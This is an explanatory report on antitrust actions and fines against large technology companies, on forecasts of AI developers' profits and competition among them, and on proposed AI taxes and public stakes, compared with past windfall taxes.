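The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly today and had not done so. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Meta's main competitor. Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos, where Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. TikTok had become much larger during the five years the case took.

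The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers who charge less on other websites and pushes them to pay for its delivery service. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 for restricting apps and devices that would make it easier to switch away from the iPhone. Neither case has reached trial.

| Case | Government sued | Position in early December 2026 |
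|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Government won in August 2024; judgment on remedies in December 2025; both sides appealing |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025; FTC appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Government won in April 2025; judge refused a break-up in September 2026; Google appealing |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Awaiting trial |
| Apple | March 2024 | Awaiting trial |

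Private antitrust suits have sometimes moved faster than government ones. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in August 2020 over their app stores. It lost most of its case against Apple but won against Google, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order giving rival app stores access to the apps in Google's store.

### Europe's fines, rules and taxes

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can fine companies without going to court first. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, €4.34 billion in 2018 over Android, €1.49 billion in 2019 over search advertising and €2.95 billion in September 2025 over advertising technology. European courts cut the Android fine to €4.1 billion and cancelled the search advertising fine.

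Antitrust cases took years, so the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. The Act sets out in advance what these platforms must and must not do, so the Commission does not have to prove in each case that a practice harmed competition. For example, Apple must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines under the Act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of its annual revenue, and Meta €200 million.

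Several governments also tax the revenue that large digital companies earn from their residents, to make up for the companies usually paying tax on their profits elsewhere. France's digital services tax is 3% and Britain's is 2%. A company with a 30% profit margin would lose a tenth of its profit to a 3% tax if it could not pass the tax on. But Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills in both countries, so its customers bear much of the cost.

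The American government has defended big technology companies abroad while suing some of them at home. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 because of its 3% digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. He also threatened tariffs after the European Commission fined Google that September. The pressure has not always worked, as Britain kept its own tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States.

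### How much the owners lost

The fines are small compared with the companies' profits. The table below compares the total of the Commission's antitrust and Digital Markets Act fines from 2017 to 2025 with the net income in the companies' annual accounts for the same years. The fines are converted to dollars at the exchange rates of the time and are not adjusted for later reductions.

| | Fines | Net income, 2017–25 | Fines as a share of income |
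|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $13.0 billion | $560 billion | 2.3% |
| Apple | $2.6 billion | $718 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta | $1.1 billion | $310 billion | 0.3% |
| Total | $16.7 billion | $1,588 billion | 1.1% |

Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, so five weeks of profit would have covered all four of its fines. In 2021 alone, it spent twice the total of those fines on payments for default search. Civil antitrust suits by the American government do not lead to fines.

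Share prices also reflect investors' expectations about the remedies. The next table subtracts the S&P 500's percentage change from Alphabet's on the main days of the two Google cases, a cruder method than a full event study.

| Date | News | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google has an illegal search monopoly | −4.5% | −3.0% | −1.5 points |
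| 21 November 2024 | Government has asked for the sale of Chrome | −4.7% | +0.5% | −5.2 points |
| 17 April 2025 | Brinkema rules against Google on advertising technology | −1.4% | +0.1% | −1.5 points |
| 7 May 2025 | Apple executive testifies that Safari searches have fallen | −7.3% | +0.4% | −7.7 points |
| 3 September 2025 | Mehta has refused the break-up and the payment ban | +9.1% | +0.5% | +8.6 points |

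Alphabet lost 8.2 points over the three days of bad legal news and regained 8.6 points, or about $220 billion, on the remedies ruling, so investors seem to have ended up about where they started on those days. Investors may have priced in some of the legal risk before August 2024, and other news will also have moved the shares. The largest fall came from evidence that people were searching with AI instead of Google, rather than from court or government action.

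Alphabet's shares rose a further 45% in the year after the remedies ruling, which added $1.3 trillion to its value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Most of that rise probably came from investors' enthusiasm for its AI products, so the one-day jump is a better measure of what the ruling was worth. Meta's shares moved roughly in line with the market on the day it won, which suggests that investors had expected the result.

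### Why the losses were small

American politicians of both parties disliked these companies enough to sue them. The first Trump administration brought the cases against Google search and Meta, and the Biden administration brought the other three. But lawsuits take years to cost a company money. Google's search judgment came more than five years after the suit, and the appeals will add at least another year. At a 10% discount rate, a break-up that permanently cut profits by 20% would reduce the company's present value by only 11% if it came six years after the suit. If investors thought the break-up had a 30% chance, they would take just over 3% off the share price.

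Delay also gives the market time to change, which often helps the defendant. TikTok, which did not exist when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, was the main reason Meta won at trial. In the Google search case, the change was generative AI. No witness at the 2023 trial described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote that it "changed the course of this case". Investors had once considered internet search a hopeless investment, but they were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might compete with Google, so he preferred to leave more to the market. Brinkema also took AI into account when she refused a break-up, although she acknowledged that it was at an earlier stage in advertising.

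Montoya thinks this reasoning has become less convincing because Google has since built its own AI into search. Mehta himself found that no rival had yet taken any of Google's market share. The Justice Department draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that AI has given competitors a brief opening, which Google could close by using its monopoly profits to buy default placement. Mehta partly accepted this argument. He extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app and allowed some AI companies to receive Google's search data. So AI developers have gained from a backlash against an older monopoly. If one of them became dominant, it could use Google's defence only while newer rivals kept appearing.

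Voters also pay nothing for the companies' main products. In Peltzman's model, a politician gains support by cutting a monopolist's price, but Google charges nothing for a search. Advertisers and publishers bear the overcharges, and consumers may notice a remedy only if it makes a product worse. Mehta cited a study that modelled Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as the default in desktop browsers. In that simulation, Google would lose a lot of its market share, but many people who preferred Google would end up using Bing because they never changed the setting, and consumers as a whole would be worse off.

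A court also needs a stronger reason to break up a company than to regulate its conduct. Mehta said the government had not shown the necessary link between the illegal contracts and Google's ownership of Chrome. Congress could have changed the rules, but the two parties disagreed about what was wrong. Many Republicans were angry that the platforms removed conservative posts, while some Democrats worried that new laws would stop them from removing harmful ones. In January 2022 a Senate committee voted 16–6, with support from both parties, for a bill that would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it.

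### Costs that fines leave out

Supporters of the Google rulings argue that the companies will lose more than the fines and share prices suggest. Google's advantage in search comes partly from the number of searches it handles, and it must now share some of the data from them. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google objects to handing competitors assets it spent more than two decades and billions of dollars building. A company in court has reason to exaggerate such losses. But if the data lets an AI company build a search engine as good as Google's, six years of sharing could cost Google far more than $13 billion. The rise in Alphabet's shares in September 2025 shows only that the remedies were milder than investors had feared, so a loss that large is still possible.

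Google could also lose a lot of money in private lawsuits, where American antitrust law lets plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Digiday's *Everything you need to know about the closing stages* reports that rival advertising exchanges, including Magnite, OpenX and PubMatic, have sued over advertising technology. Publishers such as Gannett and the Daily Mail have also sued. After its own antitrust case, Microsoft paid $750 million to AOL Time Warner, which owned Netscape, and about $1.9 billion to Sun Microsystems in a settlement that also covered patents. The two payments totaled about $2.65 billion, compared with about $3 billion in European Commission fines on Microsoft up to 2013.

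The largest cost may be the acquisitions that the companies no longer attempt. Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, as Vaheesan notes, including Android, YouTube and DoubleClick, the company behind DFP. It bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006, and YouTube's advertising alone now brings in many times that each year. Missing one such purchase could therefore cost a company more than every fine in the table.

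It is hard to know whether antitrust risk has made the large technology companies miss valuable acquisitions. The Justice Department cleared Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company, in November 2025, even though it was trying to break Google up at the time. Large companies have also obtained start-ups' technology and staff without buying the start-ups. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders, and Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection. Antitrust risk costs the large companies' owners little if it mainly changes the form of such deals, but it would cost them much more if it stopped the companies from buying the next YouTube while it was still cheap.

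## Expectations about AI profits since 2019 and whether competition limits them first

People began to argue about who should receive AI profits before there were any, whereas Google and Meta had made large profits for years before the American government sued them. In 2019, some of the people arguing about AI thought a single developer might pull far ahead and earn more than any company in history. By December 2026, several developers were competing closely, and OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

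### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By March 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, as TechCrunch noted. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts.

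OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently said in 2021 that new caps were in single digits.

OpenAI dropped its profit cap in 2025. In a letter to staff published that May (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many such companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Since October 2025, every owner has held ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price is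 more than ten times higher after 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion.

The change leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse off if OpenAI does extremely well. Suppose the investors' caps totaled $500 billion, an invented figure. If the company eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $104 billion as a 26% shareholder. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the cap but would get $1.3 trillion as a shareholder, plus the value of the extra shares.

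Altman's explanation was, in effect, that competition had made the cap unnecessary. But investors would have had little reason to want to remove a cap they never expected to reach. The single-digit caps on later investors were more likely the problem, because a fast-growing company could reach them without dominating its market. The attorneys general of California and Delaware influenced a different part of the deal. After talks with them, OpenAI's board decided to keep the nonprofit in control, but the investors still got rid of their cap.

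### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that all AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profit. The rate would depend on profit brackets, as in an income tax, but the brackets would grow with the world economy.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
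|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% ($24.12 billion) on the next $2,412 billion, and 20% ($464 billion) on the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

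A promise to share such distant profits costs a firm little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the firm a 1% chance of reaching such profits and put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. Their stated 10% discount rate seems to give about $1.1 billion instead, which is still small for a large company.

The clause would also cost little today. World output is about $110 trillion, so the first threshold is about $110 billion. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Even if all of that counted, Alphabet would owe 1% of the $22 billion above the threshold, or $220 million.

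O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause partly to prevent a backlash, hoping that payments to people who lost work would reduce public pressure for drastic measures. At these rates it would do little to prevent one, because a firm would pay substantial sums only once it earned more than $1.1 trillion a year, long after voters angry about lost jobs had gone to the polls. They accepted that taxes might be better overall, but a pledge, unlike the AI taxes that legislators have since proposed, needs no political majority, and the money could go to people in any country.

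### What investors expected in 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that trading opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion.

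An investor who wants a 10% return would pay $1.5 trillion for a steady profit of $150 billion a year. If owners received nothing for the first ten years, the same price would require a steady profit of about $390 billion a year after that. If profits kept growing, they could start lower, but both figures are above the level at which the Windfall Clause begins to apply. Investors therefore seem to see a real chance that a developer will earn more than Alphabet does now.

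### The argument that rivals will hold profits down

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) that this bet is wrong, because developers' customers can easily leave and their suppliers can charge what they like. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a company that uses a language model only sends it text and gets text back. It can change provider by editing a setting, and it keeps its own data.

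Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another alternative. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. If the leading developers raised prices together, some customers would settle for the cheaper model.

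The suppliers don't have this problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, can't make enough of them, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has long-term contracts for its output. Developers must also spend what they earn on the next model. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and a developer that stops reinvesting to keep its profits gets overtaken. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put its revenue into staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980.

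Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reach a similar conclusion from the cost of training. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If $C$ is the cost of supplying a quantity, that means

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2).$$

Goldstein and Salib use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion a year to run it for all its users, and $13 billion a year in revenue. One firm could then serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that divided the users would spend $7 billion because both have to train a model. By the strict definition, that would make AI a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training a second model is small compared with the market. After running costs, $8 billion would be left, enough to pay for eight training runs if prices held.

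Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up is cheap. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, and a follower can get close to the leader with far less computing power. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for a little over $5 million, excluding the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models usually lag the frontier by six months. They doubt that a large user base gives a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which requires little user data.

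They also sketch one possible outcome, set in 2045, with world output at $672 trillion. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but make only a 1% profit, about the margin of an American grocery chain. Each earns $100 billion, or 0.015% of world output, and would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

### Revenue, margins and prices

The 2026 accounts partly support this. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in three months. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company's operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a quarter. In 2025, OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

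Anthropic was already making money by its own adjusted measure. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion, a 10% margin, according to its prospectus (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its official loss of $80 billion came mostly from an accounting change in the value of notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives $16.8 billion of revenue and an 11% margin for the third quarter. Together the two developers therefore lost about $9 billion that quarter on revenue of almost $27 billion. Garicano and Saa-Requejo had cited a report that Anthropic expected to return to losses later in the year, but on its adjusted measure it had not done so by September.

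For now, Anthropic's margin over its computing costs is much higher than the 1% in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, where prices barely cover the cost of running the models. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing. Two quarters earlier, it took in less than 70 cents per dollar of computing.

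Open-weight models don't seem to hold Anthropic's prices down much. Customers were paying about 22 times as much per token for Claude as for MiniMax, a wide gap even if Claude finishes a job in fewer tokens. Other leading developers put more pressure on prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a more capable one that August.

Customers also respond quickly to the quality of new models. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from well over 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that rivals' models had improved while users disliked several of Anthropic's. OpenAI gained in those months, but its growth then stopped after a disappointing launch. Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) that its annualised revenue was about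 $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. This is roughly what Garicano and Saa-Requejo would predict when customers are free to leave.

The suppliers are much safer. Anthropic has agreed to pay cloud and computing companies $630 billion, and it can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, which is more than six years of revenue at the rate of its third-quarter sales. Goldstein and Salib's account of small fixed costs looks less convincing given these contracts, even though the contracts cover running models as well as training them.

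### How one developer could still become dominant

A developer's profits depend heavily on how long its lead over competitors lasts. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an equally good free model appears and the earnings stop. The developer breaks even with a six-month lead, makes $1.5 billion with a nine-month lead, and loses $1.5 billion with a three-month lead.

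There is some evidence that the lag is growing. In a comment on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a co-author of a proposal for a European AI laboratory argued that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing a May 2026 US government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The commenter thinks their developers have reported inflated test results and that a shortage of computing power may explain part of the gap.

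AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap even if the lag in months stayed the same. If progress became three times as fast, a follower six months behind would be as far behind in ability as one that is 18 months behind now. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to do this, and he notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept this as the extreme case of an advantage that grows with use. Followers would have the same kind of AI some months later, so dominance is not certain. But this scenario probably comes closest to justifying a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Politics would also matter most to owners in this scenario, because rivals would no longer be holding profits down.

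Competition may also end in consolidation, as it did in the 1890s, when railroad price wars led to bankruptcies and mergers. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts it can't cancel could fail in a similar way, and its rivals might buy its assets.

Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, thinks owners of AI infrastructure could do much better than the owners and lenders of railroads, who earned 3.5% on their capital in 1890. Railroads charged by weight and distance, could not see which farms prospered, and did not compete with farmers, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon can see which uses of AI are growing and sell competing software. When railroads went bankrupt, newcomers could use the track for decades, but AI chips last one to three years, so a crash would leave little for newcomers to buy cheaply.

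Kshirsagar's argument is stronger for the cloud companies than for the developers, whom he regards as their junior partners. Even that relationship has loosened, since Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in 2025 and Anthropic now rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. When developers charge by the token, a customer who makes a fortune with a million tokens also pays the same as one who wastes them. A developer needs weak rivals to charge the first customer more, and Kshirsagar accepts that open-weight models could prevent this.

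### Regulating AI as a public utility

If rivals did disappear, American governments could draw on their experience regulating railroads and telephones. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly and that governments should act before one forms. Goldstein and Salib summarise their proposals as regulating prices and quality, funding new competitors, building a public alternative, or giving the public a role in running the companies. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* makes a similar case from the left, comparing AI models with the electricity network and calling for a public jobs programme for displaced workers.

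Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator would have to decide what a good model is, when even leading researchers disagree about how to build the next one. They would leave even a natural monopoly alone for now, because high profits reward the developer that moves ahead, and followers soon compete those profits away. Trucks eventually weakened the railroads, and mobile phones weakened the landline. These examples offer limited reassurance, because shippers waited decades for the truck, and the Interstate Commerce Commission then kept its powers over the railroads for decades more.

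Price regulation would also fit these companies badly. Regulators let Bell earn a percentage return on its own exchanges and lines, but Anthropic rents most of its computing and spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026. Even on $10 billion of equipment, an 8% return would be $0.8 billion a year, too little to support a valuation in the trillions. A developer under such a rule would have a strong incentive to buy data centres it could rent more cheaply, which is the waste that Averch and Johnson described. It would also press the regulator to count trained models as capital, and there is no agreed way to value them.

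### AI beside the four earlier industries

| | Railroads | Standard Oil | Bell | Big Tech | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of rivals | Strong between big cities, weak in farm towns | Weak until new oilfields opened | Weak after about 1920 | Weak in search, strong in social media | Strong |
| Visibility of prices | High: farmers paid the rates | Moderate: a small household purchase | High: a regular bill | Low: users pay nothing | Low for free users, high for business customers |
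| Immobile assets | Almost everything | Refineries and pipelines | Exchanges and lines | Data centres, though software matters more | Data centres, mostly rented |
| Organised losers | Farmers and short-haul shippers | Rival refiners | Independent telephone companies | Rival software firms and publishers | Residents near data centres; workers, so far loosely |
| National-security value | High in wartime | Low at the time | High from the 1940s | Moderate | High |
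| Years from dominance to first binding limit | About 40 (early 1870s to 1910) | About 30 (early 1880s to 1911), if the break-up was binding at all | About 35 (1921 to 1956), outside telephones only | None clearly binding 17 years after Google had 80% of searches | No dominant firm yet |

The dates in the last row depend on what counts as dominance. The railroads' wait would fall to about ten years if counted from the end of their price wars, around 1900. Kshirsagar counts from the 1887 Act and gets nearly two decades.

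Investors lose less when a government acts later. At a 10% discount rate, a government that confiscated all profits from a steady stream after 30 years would take about 6% of the stream's present value, compared with 39% if it did so after ten years. AI developers may have less time than the railroads or Standard Oil did, because politicians were debating how to regulate and tax AI developers before any of them was dominant.

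National-security value helped Bell keep Western Electric in 1956, but it also led the government to take over the railroads in 1917 and the telephones in 1918. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic lists its dispute with the Pentagon among its risks for investors. If a developer's models matter to the military, the government could protect the developer or become a very demanding customer.

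### Dominant firms that escaped a backlash

The four industries are in the table because they faced a backlash, and historians write about them for the same reason. Investors therefore can't use a list of famous cases to estimate how likely a backlash is. If 40 firms had become dominant and 4 of them had faced a backlash, a study of only those 4 would suggest a probability of 100% when the true figure was 10%.

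Some dominant firms have met very little hostility. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips. Neither has faced a break-up or a cap on its prices. ASML can't sell its best machines to China because of rivalry between governments, not anger about its profits. Cisco supplied most of the internet's routers in the late 1990s, and Gillette sold most American razor blades for much of the twentieth century, without facing anything like the campaign against Standard Oil.

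Such companies sold mainly to other businesses, or sold households something too cheap to resent. Their products kept improving, and no large group could blame them for a lost farm, business or job. ASML and TSMC are also important to their own governments. These examples are also hand-picked, so they suggest what protects a firm but don't show by how much.

The selection problem affects estimates of a backlash's probability more than estimates of its cost. The famous cases should include the harshest reactions, but the Standard Oil break-up and the Google rulings cost shareholders little. Among these cases, only the railroads after 1910 clearly lost a large part of their profits over many years.

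A list of dominant private firms also errs in the other direction, by leaving out industries that governments never allowed private owners to dominate. From 1946 to 1954, for instance, American law required government ownership of nuclear reactors and their fuel. If governments came to see advanced AI as a weapon, they could impose similar restrictions on developers before those developers made any monopoly profits.

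AI developers share some of the traits that protected ASML and Cisco from political backlash. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from businesses, and the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. However, few voters have heard of ASML, while Goldstein and Salib note that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, many of whom are voters who worry about their jobs.

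## Proposals to tax AI profits or take public stakes, and earlier windfall taxes

In 2026 members of Congress began responding to those worries with bills to tax AI companies' sales and data centres' electricity, and one bill would give the public half the shares of every large AI company. None had become law by early December. Governments had taxed unusually high profits before, and two of those taxes, one American and one British, had very different results.

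### The American oil tax of 1980

In the 1970s, federal price controls kept much American oil below the world price. When President Jimmy Carter decided in 1979 to phase them out, congressional forecasters expected oil companies to gain over $400 billion in extra profit by 1990. Many people doubted that Congress would accept this without a tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. The tax became law in April 1980.

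Despite its name, the windfall profit tax was a tax on barrels of oil, not on profits. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the market price and a base price that rose with inflation. The rate was 70% for major companies' oil from older wells, and lower for smaller producers and newer wells. In 1980 the world price averaged $32.37 and the base price for old oil was $12.81, so a major company owed about $13.70 on each barrel. By 1988 the world price had fallen to $13.25 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so a major company owed nothing.

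The tax was forecast to raise $393 billion in 1980–90, but it raised $80 billion. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion in income tax. After a smaller adjustment for oil from federal land, the net gain was $38 billion. Revenue fell short mainly because forecasters had expected oil prices to keep rising, though Congress also lowered some of the rates in 1981.

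Refiners could buy imported oil instead, so producers could not pass the tax on. They absorbed it and pumped less. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced domestic output in 1980–1986 by 1.2% to 4.8%, depending on how strongly production responds to price. Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. By then it was raising almost nothing, but the industry still had to file the paperwork, and government auditors had called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry". Some of that complexity came from the number of producers, about a million counting landowners with a share in a well.

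Even so, the tax was probably a good bargain for the owners. Under the original forecast, the industry would get about half of the extra revenue from decontrol, and without the tax Congress might have kept the price controls.

### The British utilities tax of 1997

Britain's Labour Party argued that Conservative governments had sold state-owned utilities too cheaply, and it won the 1997 election with a promise to tax the resulting gains. The Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes* describes the formula, which was

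$$T = 0.23 \times (9\bar{P} - F).$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is a company's average annual profit in the first four years after its sale, and $F$ is the price at which the government sold it. The government estimated what the company had been worth when it was sold as nine times $\bar{P}$. If a water company was sold for £1,000 million and then earned £200 million a year, its estimated worth would be £1,800 million, and it would owe 23% of the £800 million difference, or £184 million.

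The formula was in substance an ordinary tax on high profits. In a 2013 opinion that Tax Notes reproduces, the US Supreme Court found that most of the companies had in effect paid 51.71% of all profits above a threshold. The formula implies a threshold of about 11% of the sale price a year.

The British government expected £5.2 billion from its windfall tax and got it. It received £2.6 billion in the first year and expected the same in the second, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. Only about 30 companies had to pay, all of them regulated firms whose profits were already in their accounts. They could not reduce the bill by producing less, because it depended on past years. The American oil tax depended on future oil prices and needed a separate calculation for each type of oil.

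The British tax had a different weakness. Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001) point out in *Labour and business taxes* that many of the investors who had made the windfall gains sold their shares long before 1997, so the cost fell on whoever held them when news of the tax reached the market. Chennells adds in *The windfall tax* that such a tax is efficient only if investors believe it will happen once. Labour kept its promise to tax the utilities only once. But Britain's 2022 levy on oil and gas profits was due to end by December 2025, and later governments raised the rate and extended it to 2030.

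Neither design would raise much from AI developers yet. OpenAI would owe nothing under Britain's formula, because it has lost money. That may be why the American proposals of 2026 mostly apply to sales, electricity or shares.

### Sanders's levy on shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned 50% of the company, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes that existing owners hold, so founders could not use special voting shares to keep control.

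The bill would also require a company to give the Treasury one more share for each share it later sold to investors or gave to staff, although Sanders describes this as a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first levy, half of it in private hands, and wants to raise $10 billion by selling shares. The new investors would supply all the money and the Treasury would own half of it, so existing private owners would lose $5 billion. They would gain from the sale only if the $10 billion paid for something worth more than $20 billion. Companies would therefore borrow when they could, which is a risky way to pay for a training run that might fail.

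Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Standard Oil had six months to break up in 1911, and it already consisted of separate companies.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic, at the price of its November share sale, would supply about $0.75 trillion of that. Much of the rest would have to come from Nvidia and the cloud companies, so the proposal is a levy on the whole AI industry more than on the developers.

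Congress could pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $1,000 a person. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. To receive the $350 billion needed each year, a 50% owner would need the companies to pay about $700 billion in dividends. Developers that lose money don't usually pay dividends, so the $1,000 payments are unlikely to start soon.

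The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that some in the industry supported sharing AI profits with the public. OpenAI, for example, has proposed a public wealth fund.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes Sanders's bill, says President Donald Trump also believes that government involvement in AI companies could benefit taxpayers and lead to more responsible management. His administration has already taken stakes in other companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the government had already awarded or promised. Intel's owners received something for their shares, and the government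 took no seat on the company's board. Sanders's levy would pay owners nothing, and he wants public directors at every company.

### Taxes on tokens and electricity

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August with two other Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees. A large AI company would pay tax either on the value of the tokens it sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of transactions while unemployment is low, and rise if unemployment rises. Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

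Linking the tax rate to unemployment is sensible. Revenue would rise if AI put millions of people out of work, when the government would need it, and the rate would stay low if AI displaced few workers. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up while developers' customers were cutting their spending.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centres use in a May article for TIME, which her office summarises in *Warren for TIME* (2026). Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'* quotes her as wanting larger data centres to pay more. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill sets a rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That annual sum is less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent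 on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

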